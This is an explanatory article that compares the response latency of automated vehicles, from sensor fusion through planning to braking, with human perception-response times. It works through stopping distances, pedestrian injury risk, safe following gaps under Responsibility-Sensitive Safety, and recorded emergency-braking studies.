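# Sensor Fusion and Actuator Control in Automated Vehicles Compared with Human Reaction Limits

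## The steps from hazard to response

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. Cameras, radar (which uses radio waves) and lidar (which uses laser light) detect the surroundings, and motion sensors track the vehicle's own movement. A computer turns these measurements into commands for the actuators, the devices that operate the brakes and steering. People often argue that such vehicles crash less because they respond to hazards sooner. In *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, a blog post for the mapping company HERE, Stefanovic (2025) puts a person's response time at about 1.5 seconds and an automated system's at "milliseconds".

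Whether those two figures measure the same thing depends on what happens between a hazard and a response. For example, a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van into the path of a car on a city street. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, uses a nearly identical case as its example of a familiar but unexpected event, the kind that matters when investigators reconstruct a collision for a court.

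### The driver's sequence

The driver first has to be looking roughly toward the hazard. Human vision spans about 200 degrees from side to side, but *The automated driver as a new road user* (Storsæter, Pitera and McCormack, 2020) puts the region of clear sight at only 20 to 30 degrees. A driver checking a mirror as the pedestrian appears loses the forward view for that moment.

*Driver Reaction Time*, a guide by Green, a specialist in crash reconstruction, divides the driver's mental processing of a hazard into four stages. The driver first senses a shape in the road, then recognizes it as a person. Next, the driver combines this with the car's speed and distance and realizes that the car and the person will collide unless something changes. Last, the driver chooses to brake or steer and prepares the movement. Surprise slows these stages. Drivers also lose time hesitating, Green writes,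 because they tend to expect a pedestrian who is breaking the rules to stop.

The driver then moves their foot from the accelerator to the brake and presses the pedal. The car does not brake at full strength immediately, because the pedal has to travel and the brakes have to engage. The time from a pedal press or braking command to full deceleration is called the brake build-up time. Green estimates it at 0.3 seconds in an emergency, with the caveat that recent data suggest a longer time and that drivers do not always press the pedal all the way.

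### The machine's sequence

The machine's sequence starts with a wait because a camera takes exposures at intervals. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (Saito, Hagura and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence in a production driving computer from the carmaker Sony Honda Mobility. The cameras deliver an image every 33 milliseconds and the lidar delivers a scan every 50, while the computer begins a new processing pass every 100. If the pedestrian comes into view from behind the van just after a pass has begun, up to a tenth of a second goes by before the computer starts processing any data about her.

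Detection comes next. A neural network extracts features from each camera's image and combines them with the lidar and radar data into one overhead view of the scene. Combining measurements from several sensors into one estimate of the vehicle's surroundings and their motion is called sensor fusion. Tracking software links detections across successive passes to calculate the pedestrian's speed and direction, and prediction software extends her path into the next few seconds. A planner then computes where the car should go and how fast. In the Sony Honda system, the planner outputs a trajectory of 50 points, a tenth of a second apart. A motion controller converts the trajectory into commands, and braking force builds at the wheels.

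Saito and colleagues measured an average of 296 milliseconds from the camera's exposure to the planner's output, excluding the motion controller and the brakes. The computer runs several passes at once, each at a different stage, so it produces a new plan every 100 milliseconds, but each plan is based on a view of the street that is about 300 milliseconds old. The steps do not have to be separate programs. A second path in the same computer goes straight from the fused picture to a trajectory. In ordinary driving, this shorter path controls the car, and the step-by-step output serves as a check on route and traffic rules.

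The two sequences match closely enough that Storsæter and colleagues fit human and automated drivers into one framework. However, computer logs can time-stamp every message between steps, while a driver's decision leaves no such record. Muscles show electrical activity before they visibly move, as Green notes, so the decision comes before any movement an observer could time.

### Where the clock starts and stops

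The pedestrian is already present while she is hidden behind the van. She becomes visible when some part of her clears its edge, and recognisable as a threat later, when her stride shows that she will not stop there. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, she covers half a metre in a third of a second. Starting the clock when she is recognisable as a threat instead of when she first appears can therefore change the result by more than the 296 milliseconds that the Sony Honda computer takes to produce a plan.

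In ordinary traffic, there is often no clear point from which to start timing a response. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), a study from the robotaxi company Waymo, gives the example of a driver who slows for a red light before the car ahead has braked. A "response time" measured from that car's brake lights would mean very little. The study instead starts the clock at the first surprising evidence, meaning the first observation that contradicts what the driver expected. This also works for the pedestrian, but the starting point then depends on what a driver expects of people beside parked vans.

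Sources also disagree about when reaction time ends. SAE International, which standardises much of the field's vocabulary, ends it at the first observable response, such as a movement of the hand or foot (quoted in *SAE Standards*, the documentation for Pydre, a tool for driving-simulator data). Green, in *Let's Get Real About Perception-Response Time*, ends it when the foot touches the brake pedal or the hands start to turn the wheel. Lifting the foot off the accelerator would therefore count as a response under SAE's definition but not Green's. A test engineer with an accelerometer might instead use the first deceleration or full deceleration, each of which includes some or all of the brake build-up time.

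In an automated vehicle, the closest equivalent to perception-response time is end-to-end latency, the time from a physical event in front of the sensors to the vehicle's command to its brakes or steering. Published figures often leave out part of this interval. In field tests reported in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a driving model met a 1.2-second deadline when only its own computation was timed, but the median was 1.50 seconds when input and output handling were included. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) reports a typical delay of 59.5 milliseconds between image capture and motor signal in a model-scale car. The neural network accounted for 2.5 milliseconds of that delay, and the total excluded the camera's exposure and readout.

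Comparisons of human and machine reaction times can mislead when the two are measured differently. In *(hu)Man vs. Machine*, Amaritei, Blackadder and colleagues (2026) compared the 277-millisecond latency of a student racing team's software with the roughly 330 milliseconds that elite racing drivers need to press a button, and concluded that the software was quicker. A different button test reverses the result. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) tested a cross-section of 1,469 adults from one New Zealand town and found an average of 231 milliseconds, or 213 after subtracting the delays of the screen and the mouse.

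Neither result is very relevant to the pedestrian case. The volunteers in New Zealand sat with a finger on a mouse button, practised 20 times, and pressed as fast as they could whenever a large, high-contrast bull's-eye appeared, every second or two. They did not have to identify anything, choose a response or move a foot. In the experiments behind *Reaction time*, an entry in Harvard's BioNumbers database, the average rose from 220 to 384 milliseconds once people had to recognise a signal before responding. Choosing between responses adds more time. Green gives the usual formula, a + b log₂ N, where N is the number of possible signals and a and b are constants. Each doubling of N therefore adds the same amount of time.

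The racing software did far more than a button press requires, but in a competition where coloured cones mark the track and the cars reach about 30 km/h. Amaritei and colleagues themselves warn that equating human reaction times with computing latency may be inadequate, since most human studies use simple stimuli and an experienced driver already has an idea of what could happen next.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops |
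|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction time (Woods and colleagues) | Target appears on a screen | Finger presses a button |
| Perception-response time | Hazard becomes visible | First braking or steering action |
| Exposure-to-plan time (Saito and colleagues) | Front camera's exposure | Planner's output |
| End-to-end latency | Physical event in front of the sensors | Command to brakes or steering |
| Brake build-up time | Pedal press or braking command | Full deceleration |

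### Emergency braking, driver assistance and automated driving

When the pedestrian steps out, the sequence that follows depends on the system in the car. SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. According to The Robot Report, its 2021 chart labels Levels 0 to 2 driver support and Levels 3 to 5 automated driving. An automated driving system (ADS) does the whole driving task, though at Levels 3 and 4 only under defined conditions. At Level 3, a person must take over when the system requests it. A Level 4 system does not need a person to take over within its defined conditions, and a Level 5 system is not limited to such conditions.

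Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes a human-driven car when a collision is imminent. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) allows for such crash-avoidance features in vehicles at any level of driving automation. They do not count as driving automation on their own because, as SAE International explained in an earlier edition, a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. With AEB, the human and machine sequences run in parallel. The system is a backstop for the driver, so when it brakes depends on how its engineers defined "imminent" as well as on the speed of the computer.

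In supervised driver assistance, such as a Level 2 system that steers and keeps its distance, the driver's sequence follows the software's. If the software misses the pedestrian, the supervising driver has to notice that the car is failing to brake before starting to respond. Amaritei and colleagues cite up to 6 to 8 seconds for a person to take control with no prior information. A Level 4 ADS has only its own sequence. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, stress that such a system performs the entire driving task without relying on immediate human intervention. A good result for AEB is therefore weak evidence about an ADS, and vice versa.

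### Avoiding the conflict and avoiding the collision

Some drivers would have slowed down before the pedestrian appeared, because a van can hide a person. They would then have stopped gently when the pedestrian stepped out, so there would have been no emergency response to measure.

A conflict is a situation in which road users will collide unless one of them takes urgent evasive action. Conflict avoidance means driving so that conflicts do not arise, while collision avoidance means urgent braking or steering once one has arisen. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), a Waymo study of reconstructed fatal crashes, treats the two as separate effects but examines only collision avoidance. The testing programme that Kusano and colleagues describe also covers only collision avoidance, in urgent situations that begin with another road user's surprising action.

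Response speed matters almost only in collision avoidance. Schoettle (2017), in *Sensor Fusion*, lists large physical obstructions, such as a van, among the limits that human eyes, cameras, radar and lidar share. Until the pedestrian emerges from behind the van, even the fastest computer cannot respond to her, and only the car's speed and its distance from the van can help her. People learn to anticipate hazards with practice. Storsæter and colleagues cite research in which experienced drivers avoided hazards this way, while inexperienced drivers reacted to them. The models of human driving used as benchmarks for automated vehicles have also begun to include anticipation. Waymo (2026) says its newest reference driver model, a computer model of how a careful and competent person would respond, can represent anticipation, whereas many older models covered only last-second manoeuvres.

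### The latency argument

The argument from faster response has four premises. Jesse Levinson of the robotaxi company Zoox combined several of them in a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme, citing sensors all round the vehicle, several types of sensor, and a reaction "much, much faster than a human can" manage. Housel (2026), in *Self-driving cars*, writes more cautiously that automated vehicles could in theory outperform people at both monitoring the road and controlling the car.

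One premise is that an automated vehicle senses in every direction at once, without interruption. Waymo advertises a driver that "never gets drunk, tired, or distracted". The evidence relevant to this premise includes measurements of sensors' range, field of view and performance in rain or darkness, as well as studies of where people look while driving. Neither shows that the software correctly interprets what the sensors detect.

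The machine also computes faster than people decide. Testing this requires experiments on drivers and latency measurements on vehicles, timed between comparable points. Storsæter and colleagues caution that whether machines react faster, as is usually assumed, depends on how much data the system has to analyse. Tests should also report tail latency, the delay in the slowest small share of cases, such as the slowest 1 in 100, because an average can hide slow responses and a single late response can cause a crash.

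By design, an automated vehicle acts without a foot or a hand, which removes a movement that Green puts at 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. How quickly the actuators then build up force remains open, but it can be measured directly in bench tests and on test tracks.

The last premise, that earlier action prevents crashes, is the hardest to test. Calculations show how much difference acting a tenth of a second earlier makes to speed or distance. Track tests show whether a real car achieves that difference with a dummy pedestrian. Counterfactual simulations replay a recorded or reconstructed event with a different driver or system in control. Crash rates are closest to what people care about, but they depend on everything a vehicle does, including slowing down beside parked vans, so a low rate alone does not show that the computer's speed prevented crashes.

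All four premises could hold and the car could still hit the pedestrian, because none of them requires the response to be correct. Housel says identifying the objects ahead is the bigger challenge for both people and machines. Engineers can make a system brake sooner by letting it act on weaker evidence, but this causes more false activations, in which the car brakes for a hazard that is not there or that needs no braking. Crash investigations provide the most direct evidence here, because they can establish whether a vehicle that hit someone responded slowly or misjudged what was in front of it.

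## What an earlier response is worth

A car that takes t seconds to respond to a hazard covers vt metres in that time, where v is its speed. If it then slows at a constant rate a, it needs v/a seconds to stop and averages half its original speed, which gives a braking distance of v²/2a. The total stopping distance is therefore

d = vt + v²/2a

Suppose the car approaching the parked van is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and can brake at 8 m/s². A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds, Stefanovic's figure for people, covers 20.8 metres before braking and 12.1 metres while braking, or 32.9 metres in all. A machine that responds in 0.5 seconds covers 6.9 metres before braking and stops within 19.0 metres. The half-second is an assumption that Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) also use in a worked example in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. It allows about 0.2 seconds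 beyond the time the Sony Honda computer needs to produce a plan.

The deceleration used here is slightly low for a dry road. Miller, King and colleagues (2023), in *Decelerations for Vehicles with Anti-lock Brake Systems (ABS) on Dry Asphalt*, braked 20 late-model vehicles from 65 km/h and measured average decelerations between 0.87 and 1.08 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². The formula also leaves out the time the brakes take to reach full strength, and a delay of 0.3 seconds would add about 2 metres to both totals. Swerving sometimes avoids a collision when braking cannot, but it needs a separate calculation.

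### When the distance is too short

Braking over a distance x reduces the square of the speed by 2ax. If the pedestrian appears D metres ahead and the car cannot stop in time, it hits her at a speed of

u = √(v² − 2a(D − vt))

This holds when D is greater than vt. At shorter distances, the car reaches her before it starts to brake, so u equals v.

When the pedestrian is 40 metres away, both the driver and the machine stop in time, so the machine's one-second lead makes no difference to her. At 25 metres, the machine stops with 6 metres to spare, while the driver has only 4.2 metres left for braking and hits her at 40 km/h. At 15 metres, both hit her, the driver at 50 km/h and the machine at 29 km/h. At 5 metres, both hit her at 50 km/h, because the machine travels 6.9 metres before its brakes act.

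An earlier response therefore helps only if the hazard appears at a distance between v·t(fast) and v·t(slow) + v²/2a, which in this example is 6.9 to 32.9 metres. Up to 19 metres, the machine still collides, but at a lower speed than the driver would. From 19 to 32.9 metres, it prevents a collision that the driver would have had.

Much smaller differences in response time can also matter if the hazard appears at the right distance. A car at 50 km/h travels only 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. But a braking car loses most of its speed in the last part of its braking distance, and 1.4 metres before it comes to rest, it is still moving at 17 km/h. If one car stops just short of the pedestrian, an identical car that brakes a tenth of a second later hits her at that speed.

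The number of real hazards that fall inside the window depends on where pedestrians step out and how fast cars are going when they do, so the calculation cannot show it. A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds but has slowed to 40 km/h beside the van needs 24.4 metres to stop, so this driver also avoids the pedestrian at 25 metres. At 33 km/h, the same driver stops in 19 metres, which is the distance the machine needs at 50 km/h.

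### Speed, wet roads and the friction floor

The window grows faster than speed, because braking distance rises with the square of speed. It also grows on slippery roads, where braking takes longer.

| Speed and deceleration | Braking distance alone | Total, 0.5 s response | Total, 1.5 s response | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h, 8 m/s² | 4.3 m | 8.5 m | 16.8 m | 4.2–16.8 m |
| 50 km/h, 8 m/s² | 12.1 m | 19.0 m | 32.9 m | 6.9–32.9 m |
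| 100 km/h, 8 m/s² | 48.2 m | 62.1 m | 89.9 m | 13.9–89.9 m |
| 50 km/h, 3.7 m/s² (poor wet road) | 26.1 m | 33.0 m | 46.9 m | 6.9–46.9 m |
| 50 km/h, 1 m/s² (ice) | 96.5 m | 103.4 m | 117.3 m | 6.9–117.3 m |

The benefit at a given point in the window can be small even when the window is wide. On ice, with the pedestrian 60 metres away, the driver hits her at 39 km/h and the automated vehicle at 34 km/h. Responding a second earlier still shortens the stopping distance by 13.9 metres, but that is a small part of a total of more than 100 metres.

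The braking distance in the second column is the stopping distance if the response time is zero, and no sensor or computer can reduce it. Friction limits how hard the tyres can push against the road, so on a level road the deceleration cannot exceed μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. *VLM-CASE* (2026), which proposes safety limits that adapt to the weather, caps the assumed deceleration at μg and adds following distance when the sensors perform poorly.

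How much a wet road raises the floor depends on the road and the car. The 3.7 m/s² in the table comes from a friction coefficient of 0.38, the Danish road-design value for 50 km/h that Greibe (2007) quotes in *Braking distance, friction and behaviour*. Modern cars can brake much harder than that on good asphalt. In *Vehicle Deceleration Levels during Wet-to-Dry Transitions on an Asphalt Surface*, Ahrens, Arnold and colleagues (2026) tested two cars with antilock brakes and measured average decelerations of 0.79 and 0.82 g on the wet surface and 0.90 and 0.96 g on the dry one. Rain would have lengthened the braking distance there by only about a sixth. Road designers have reason to assume less friction, since their values must also cover worn tyres and polished surfaces.

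Drivers do not always brake as hard as friction allows. According to Greibe, American braking studies found that most motorists brake at more than 4.5 m/s² when they stop for an unexpected object, and about 90 percent at more than 3.4 m/s². At 4.5 m/s², the braking distance from 50 km/h is 21.4 metres instead of 12.1, which adds as much distance as two thirds of a second of delay. A machine that always brakes fully would therefore stop in a shorter distance even if it responded no sooner than the driver. Weaker braking can also outweigh a faster response. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes a reference driver model, based on a United Nations regulation, that responds after 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². From 50 km/h it needs 20.9 metres to stop, more than the machine that responds later but brakes harder.

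### From impact speed to injury

A lower impact speed is worth something only because it reduces injury. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, estimated by how much. The two researchers, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), analysed 202 American crashes in which the front of a vehicle struck a pedestrian aged 16 or over. For each level of severity they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped function that rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. With the other factors at their sample averages, the risk of a serious or fatal injury at an impact speed of s km/h is

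p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.460 − 0.091(s − 42.8)))

The risk reaches 10 percent at 24 km/h, a common benchmark for a "safe" impact speed, and 50 percent at 49 km/h.

If the pedestrian appears at 25 metres, the driver hits her at 40 km/h, which carries a risk of about one in three, while the machine stops in time and removes that risk. At 15 metres, the machine still hits her but reduces the risk from slightly over half to about 15 percent. Counting only collisions would miss this reduction. Her risk of death is lower throughout, about 10 percent at 50 km/h and 3 percent at 40 km/h.

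These percentages are less certain than the speeds that go into them. Police-reported crashes are more likely to involve severe injuries, so Monfort and Mueller had to reweight their sample to match national figures. On an earlier American curve, based on crashes from the 1990s, the risk of death reaches 10 percent at 39 km/h instead of 50. The risk also depends on the vehicle's shape. As impact speed rises from 24 to 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury rises from 9 to 52 percent for a car of median height, but from 11 to 91 percent for a median pickup truck. The same reduction in speed therefore protects a pedestrian more when the vehicle is tall.

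### The car behind

The calculation changes when the hazard is another moving car. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed v, with a time gap of T seconds between the back of the first and the front of the second. The first car brakes as hard as it can, and the driver behind does the same after a response time of t. Both cars have the same braking distance, s.

Hutchinson (2008), in *Tailgating*, measures positions from where the front car's rear was when that car started to brake. The rear comes to rest at s. The front of the following car starts vT metres behind this point, travels vt before braking and s while braking, so it would come to rest at s + v(t − T). It hits the car ahead if t is greater than T and stops short if t is smaller, regardless of speed or braking strength. Better brakes on both cars would not prevent the collision, as Hutchinson points out, although they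 would help a driver who notices a stationary car late.

The front car's response time does not appear in the condition either. Suppose the automated car stops for the pedestrian, and the driver behind is following 1 second back and responds in 1.5 seconds. The gap is 6.9 metres too short, and the following car hits the stationary automated car at 38 km/h. If this driver brakes at only 4.5 m/s² while the automated car brakes at 8 m/s², even a 2-second gap is slightly too small. A car that responds quickly and brakes hard can therefore avoid the pedestrian and still be struck from behind. Crash records are needed to determine how often this happens in service.

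Drivers often follow more closely than the condition allows. Hutchinson cites a median gap of about 1 second on a British motorway and a most common gap of 0.5 seconds on a French one. Most of these drivers do not crash, because the car ahead seldom brakes with full force and they watch the traffic beyond it. Hutchinson reviewed 27 rear-end crashes that investigators had studied in depth and found that close following played a part in only six, mostly a minimal one. Inattention was a more frequent cause. An automated vehicle might prevent many of those crashes by monitoring the road constantly, rather than by computing quickly.

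A shortfall can also pass from car to car. If every driver in a line of cars at 100 km/h responds half a second too late for the gap ahead, each car has 13.9 metres less to stop in than the one before. When the first car brakes at a moderate 5 m/s², the second must brake at 6.1 m/s², the third at 7.8 and the fourth at 10.9, which is more than most cars can manage. The fourth driver crashes despite being no slower than the others. Indrajit Chatterjee analysed video of 41 waves of sudden braking on a Minneapolis freeway for the University of Minnesota's *What’s really behind rear-end highway crashes?* and found that a significant share of drivers kept gaps shorter than their reaction times. Brill (1972) had worked out the theory in *A Car-Following Model Relating Reaction Times and Temporal Headways to Accident Frequency*, in which adding a fixed amount to the average reaction time multiplies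 the probability of a collision. Cutting a tenth of a second would therefore help most in traffic where collisions were already likely.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Equal speeds and equal brakes are convenient assumptions that real traffic does not respect. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, drop both. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye and turns rules such as "do not hit someone from behind" into mathematics. In slightly simplified notation, the smallest safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction is

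d = v₁ρ + ½a₀ρ² + (v₁ + a₀ρ)²/2a₁ − v₂²/2a₂

or zero if the result is negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Speed of the rear car | 25 m/s (90 km/h) |
| v₂ | Speed of the front car | 25 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s or 1.5 s |
| a₀ | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 0.3 g |
| a₁ | Weakest braking of the rear car after that | 0.6 g |
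| a₂ | Hardest braking of the front car | 1 g |

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before braking, with the pessimistic assumption that it is accelerating. The third is its braking distance from the resulting higher speed, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the two cars have the same speed and brakes and the rear car does not accelerate, the formula reduces to d = vρ, the condition derived above for the car behind.

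A response time of 0.5 seconds gives a minimum distance of 40.5 metres, which matches a value that Koopman and colleagues tabulate. A response time of 1.5 seconds gives 82.5 metres. The extra second adds 42 metres, of which 25 are the distance covered at 90 km/h. Most of the rest comes from having to brake from a higher speed. Even with an instant response, the formula requires 21 metres, because the rear car might brake less strongly than the front one.

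Whenever the distance falls below the minimum, the rear car has ρ seconds before it must brake at a₁ or harder, and it must keep braking until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, and *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result with theorem-proving software. The proof depends on the values in the table being right, so it no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than a₂. Setting a₂ extremely high would remove that risk, but the rear car would then have to treat every car ahead as a stationary object. Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula compares only the positions where the cars come to rest. If the rear car has better brakes than the front one, a case the original proof excludes, it could hit the front car midway through the stop even though its calculated stopping point is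 behind the front car's.

Friction has the largest effect here too. If the rear car might be on ice and able to brake at only 0.05 g while the front car still has good grip, the table by Koopman and colleagues gives a following distance of 695 metres for the same half-second response. They note that this would be impractical to enforce in ordinary conditions, and suggest switching between sets of assumptions as the road changes. To do this, a car has to recognise the ice before it needs to brake.

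Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect regulators to set the values, and note that an automated car could use a shorter response time than a person. The car could keep the 82.5-metre gap and have 42 metres in reserve, or close up to 40.5 metres. With cars 5 metres long, closing up would raise the capacity of a lane from about 1,000 vehicles an hour to nearly 2,000, but the formula would then leave no more margin than before. Even 40.5 metres is longer than the average gap human drivers leave. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports an average of 1.42 seconds on highways, or 35.5 metres at this speed.

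The same choice arises beside the parked van, where the machine's faster response can be used to drive faster. A machine that responds in 0.5 seconds can travel at 69 km/h and still stop within the 32.9 metres that the driver needs to stop from 50 km/h. If the pedestrian then steps out 15 metres ahead, the machine hits her at 61 km/h, while the driver hits her at 50 km/h.

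## How quickly people respond

Stefanovic's figure of 1.5 seconds for human drivers matches the response time for a surprise in Green's 2000 review of a large number of braking experiments. Green concluded that expectation matters most, because it changes the response time by a factor of two. Drivers who know when and where a signal will appear can move a foot from the accelerator to the brake in 0.70 to 0.75 seconds. They take about 1.25 seconds to respond to an unexpected but common signal, such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds when an object suddenly moves into their path.

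Heikki Summala, a traffic psychologist, objected that Green's values don't account for urgency. On real roads, when drivers came upon an obstacle about 4 seconds before they would have hit it, they braked after an average of 1.0 to 1.3 seconds, depending on the site. According to *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016), later experiments on test tracks and in simulators supported Summala by showing that people respond sooner when they have less time. Green's values are averages over situations of very different urgency, so they depend partly on which situations researchers chose to stage.

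### Surprise experiments and their spread

Drivers are hard to surprise in an experiment because they expect something to happen. *Brake Perception-Reaction Times of Older and Younger Drivers* describes an experiment that addressed this by having people in three age groups (20 to 40, 65 to 69, and 70 or over) drive their own cars on ordinary roads long enough to relax before anything made them brake. Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow (2025) list the result under the name of the lead researcher, Lerner, in *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design*, a webinar for American road designers. The 56 drivers responded in 1.51 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.40 seconds, and one in twenty took longer than 2.20 seconds. At 50 km/h, a driver who takes 2.20 seconds to respond travels 9.6 metres further before braking than the average driver does.

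The same list shows how much the setting matters.

| Setting | Drivers or events | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test track, object the driver expects | 26 | 0.59 s | 0.19 s |
| Test track, unexpected object | 38 | 0.99 s | 0.22 s |
| Own car, staged surprise (Lerner) | 56 | 1.51 s | 0.40 s |
| Ordinary traffic, drivers unaware of being observed | 1,644 | 1.21 s | 0.63 s |
| Recorded everyday driving, unexpected hazard | 159 | 1.51 s | 1.24 s |

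Among drivers without a warning, average response times on the test track and in everyday driving differ by half a second, but the standard deviation is more than five times as large in everyday driving. In a track experiment, every driver faces the same obstacle at about the same distance, while recordings of everyday driving include both sudden emergencies and ones that develop slowly. The slowest 5 percent of drivers in the last row took more than 8.4 seconds, which is longer than anyone needs to process an obstacle. Either they were looking elsewhere or the timing began well before they had any reason to brake.

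Some experiments also leave out part of the delay. Green, on the website Visual Expert, describes an experiment by Olson and Sivak in which drivers took about 1.1 seconds on average to respond to an obstacle. The researchers took each driver back to the scene afterwards and asked where they had first noticed the obstacle. They measured the response from that point, which left out any time when the obstacle was visible but unnoticed. Drivers were also expecting the obstacle when they returned, which may have changed their answers.

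### The 2.5 seconds in road design

American road designers assume a longer response time of 2.5 seconds when they calculate how far ahead a driver must be able to see. They also assume gentle braking of 3.4 m/s². At 50 km/h, this gives a stopping distance of 63 metres, nearly twice the 32.9 metres for the driver who responds in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s².

The 2.5-second design value is deliberately cautious. AASHTO (1994), the association of state highway officials that publishes the standard, wrote that the value should be larger than the average and long enough for nearly all drivers. The Federal Highway Administration puts normal response times at about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds and notes that the design value exceeds the 90th percentile. Because 2.5 seconds describes a slow driver, a fair comparison would use a machine's tail latency. Using its average latency would exaggerate the machine's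 advantage.

Megat Johari, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Design Parameters Related to Stopping Sight Distance*, trace the design assumptions to data from the late 1990s. Newer evidence comes from SHRP 2, an American project that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their own cars. Savolainen and colleagues found that drivers in the project's crashes and near-crashes had a mean response time of 1.3 seconds and a 90th percentile of 2.2 seconds. They propose lowering the design response time to 2.2 seconds and, on urban roads, assuming braking of about 4.6 m/s², which would reduce the required sight distance at 50 km/h to 52 metres.

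Even 2.5 seconds is not always enough time for a driver to respond. According to the National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025), drivers respond in about 1.6 seconds to an unexpected obstacle that is clearly visible and straight ahead. If the obstacle is unlit at night, or blends into its background and lies off to one side, they can take 5 seconds or more. At 60 km/h and above, most drivers using low-beam headlights cannot see a very dark, unexpected obstacle in time to stop. Most of the delay comes before they recognise that anything is there, so deciding faster would not help them much.

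### Braking in recorded emergencies

Markkula and colleagues wanted to learn what drivers respond to, so they studied 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes in which a driver hit, or almost hit, the vehicle ahead. Most came from SHRP 2, and 100 came from commercial fleets of cars, trucks and buses in the United States and Africa. They measured the apparent width of the vehicle ahead in each frame of the forward video and estimated from the acceleration record when the driver began to brake.

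A vehicle of width w at a distance D fills an angle of about θ = w/D in the driver's view. If the gap closes at a speed c, this angle grows at a rate of wc/D², an effect that researchers call looming. Dividing the growth rate by the angle gives

(wc/D²) / (w/D) = c/D

which is the inverse of the time to collision, D/c. A driver can therefore judge urgency from the image alone, without knowing the distance, the speed or the size of the vehicle ahead.

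The turning point in the recordings was a ratio of about 0.2 per second, or a time to collision of 5 seconds. In 142 events, looming had already passed this level when the driver looked back at the road. All but one of these drivers braked within a second. They took 0.42 seconds on average and tended to be faster in more urgent situations. In another 122 events, the driver was watching the road as looming built up. Two thirds of these drivers braked within a second after it reached 0.2, while 16 percent braked earlier and 18 percent later.

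Brake lights explained much less. They were on throughout the driver's last look at the road in 59 percent of these events and off throughout in 7 percent. In the rest, drivers usually braked more than a second after the lights came on, and sometimes five or six seconds.

Reaction times measured from the moment the brake lights come on vary with how hard the front car brakes. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, 1.5 seconds apart. If the front car brakes at 5 m/s², the looming ratio reaches 0.2 after 0.8 seconds. If it brakes at 2 m/s², this takes 1.8 seconds. A driver who always brakes half a second after that point would have a measured reaction time of 1.3 seconds in the first case and 2.3 in the second, with no change in alertness. Markkula and colleagues conclude that values such as Green's 1.5 seconds mostly reflect how quickly the researchers' scenarios became urgent.

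The link with urgency looks real, although the recordings understate how many people brake early. Drivers who did so avoided even a near-crash and never entered the data. Markkula and colleagues accept that this may distort the figures but give two reasons why it cannot explain the pattern. Responses cluster shortly after the 0.2 level and then drop off sharply, whereas the slow end of an ordinary distribution would fade gradually. The pattern also predicted average response times in four simulator studies, where no such selection takes place. Those averages ranged from 1 to 3 seconds, and the prediction accounted for 73 percent of the variation between them.

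The drivers also built up deceleration faster when looming was stronger, so someone who braked late partly made up for it by braking harder. Some of the slowest responses came when the other vehicle had given a misleading cue. In one case, a slower vehicle signalled that it would leave the motorway, then stayed in the lane and stopped.

### Surprise as the start of the clock

Looming applies to a vehicle straight ahead, but not to a car that fails to give way at a junction. Researchers at Waymo developed a more general account that starts with what the driver believes, for example that the car ahead will keep its speed. As long as the driver's observations fit that belief, the driver has no need to respond urgently. As in Waymo's earlier study, response time is measured from the first surprising evidence.

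The driver then gathers more evidence, quickly if the car ahead brakes hard and slowly if it only eases off. Once the evidence passes a threshold, the driver brakes or swerves. A low threshold makes drivers respond early but sometimes unnecessarily, as automated systems do in false activations, while a high threshold makes them respond too late.

To turn this into a prediction, the researchers measured the ramp-up time r, which runs from the first surprising evidence to the point when the conflict is unmistakable. For rear-end conflicts, they placed that point where the image of the vehicle ahead grows by 0.05 radians per second. Two people marked the times on SHRP 2 videos and discussed any disagreement of 0.3 seconds or more. After leaving out drivers who were drowsy or had looked away, the researchers had 36 events, which gave the formula

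response time = 0.63 + 0.47r

with both times in seconds. When the evidence arrives all at once, r is zero and the predicted response time is 0.63 seconds. Each additional second of ramp-up adds about half a second. This clock stops when the car starts to slow, so it includes the movement of the foot and the first part of the brake build-up time.

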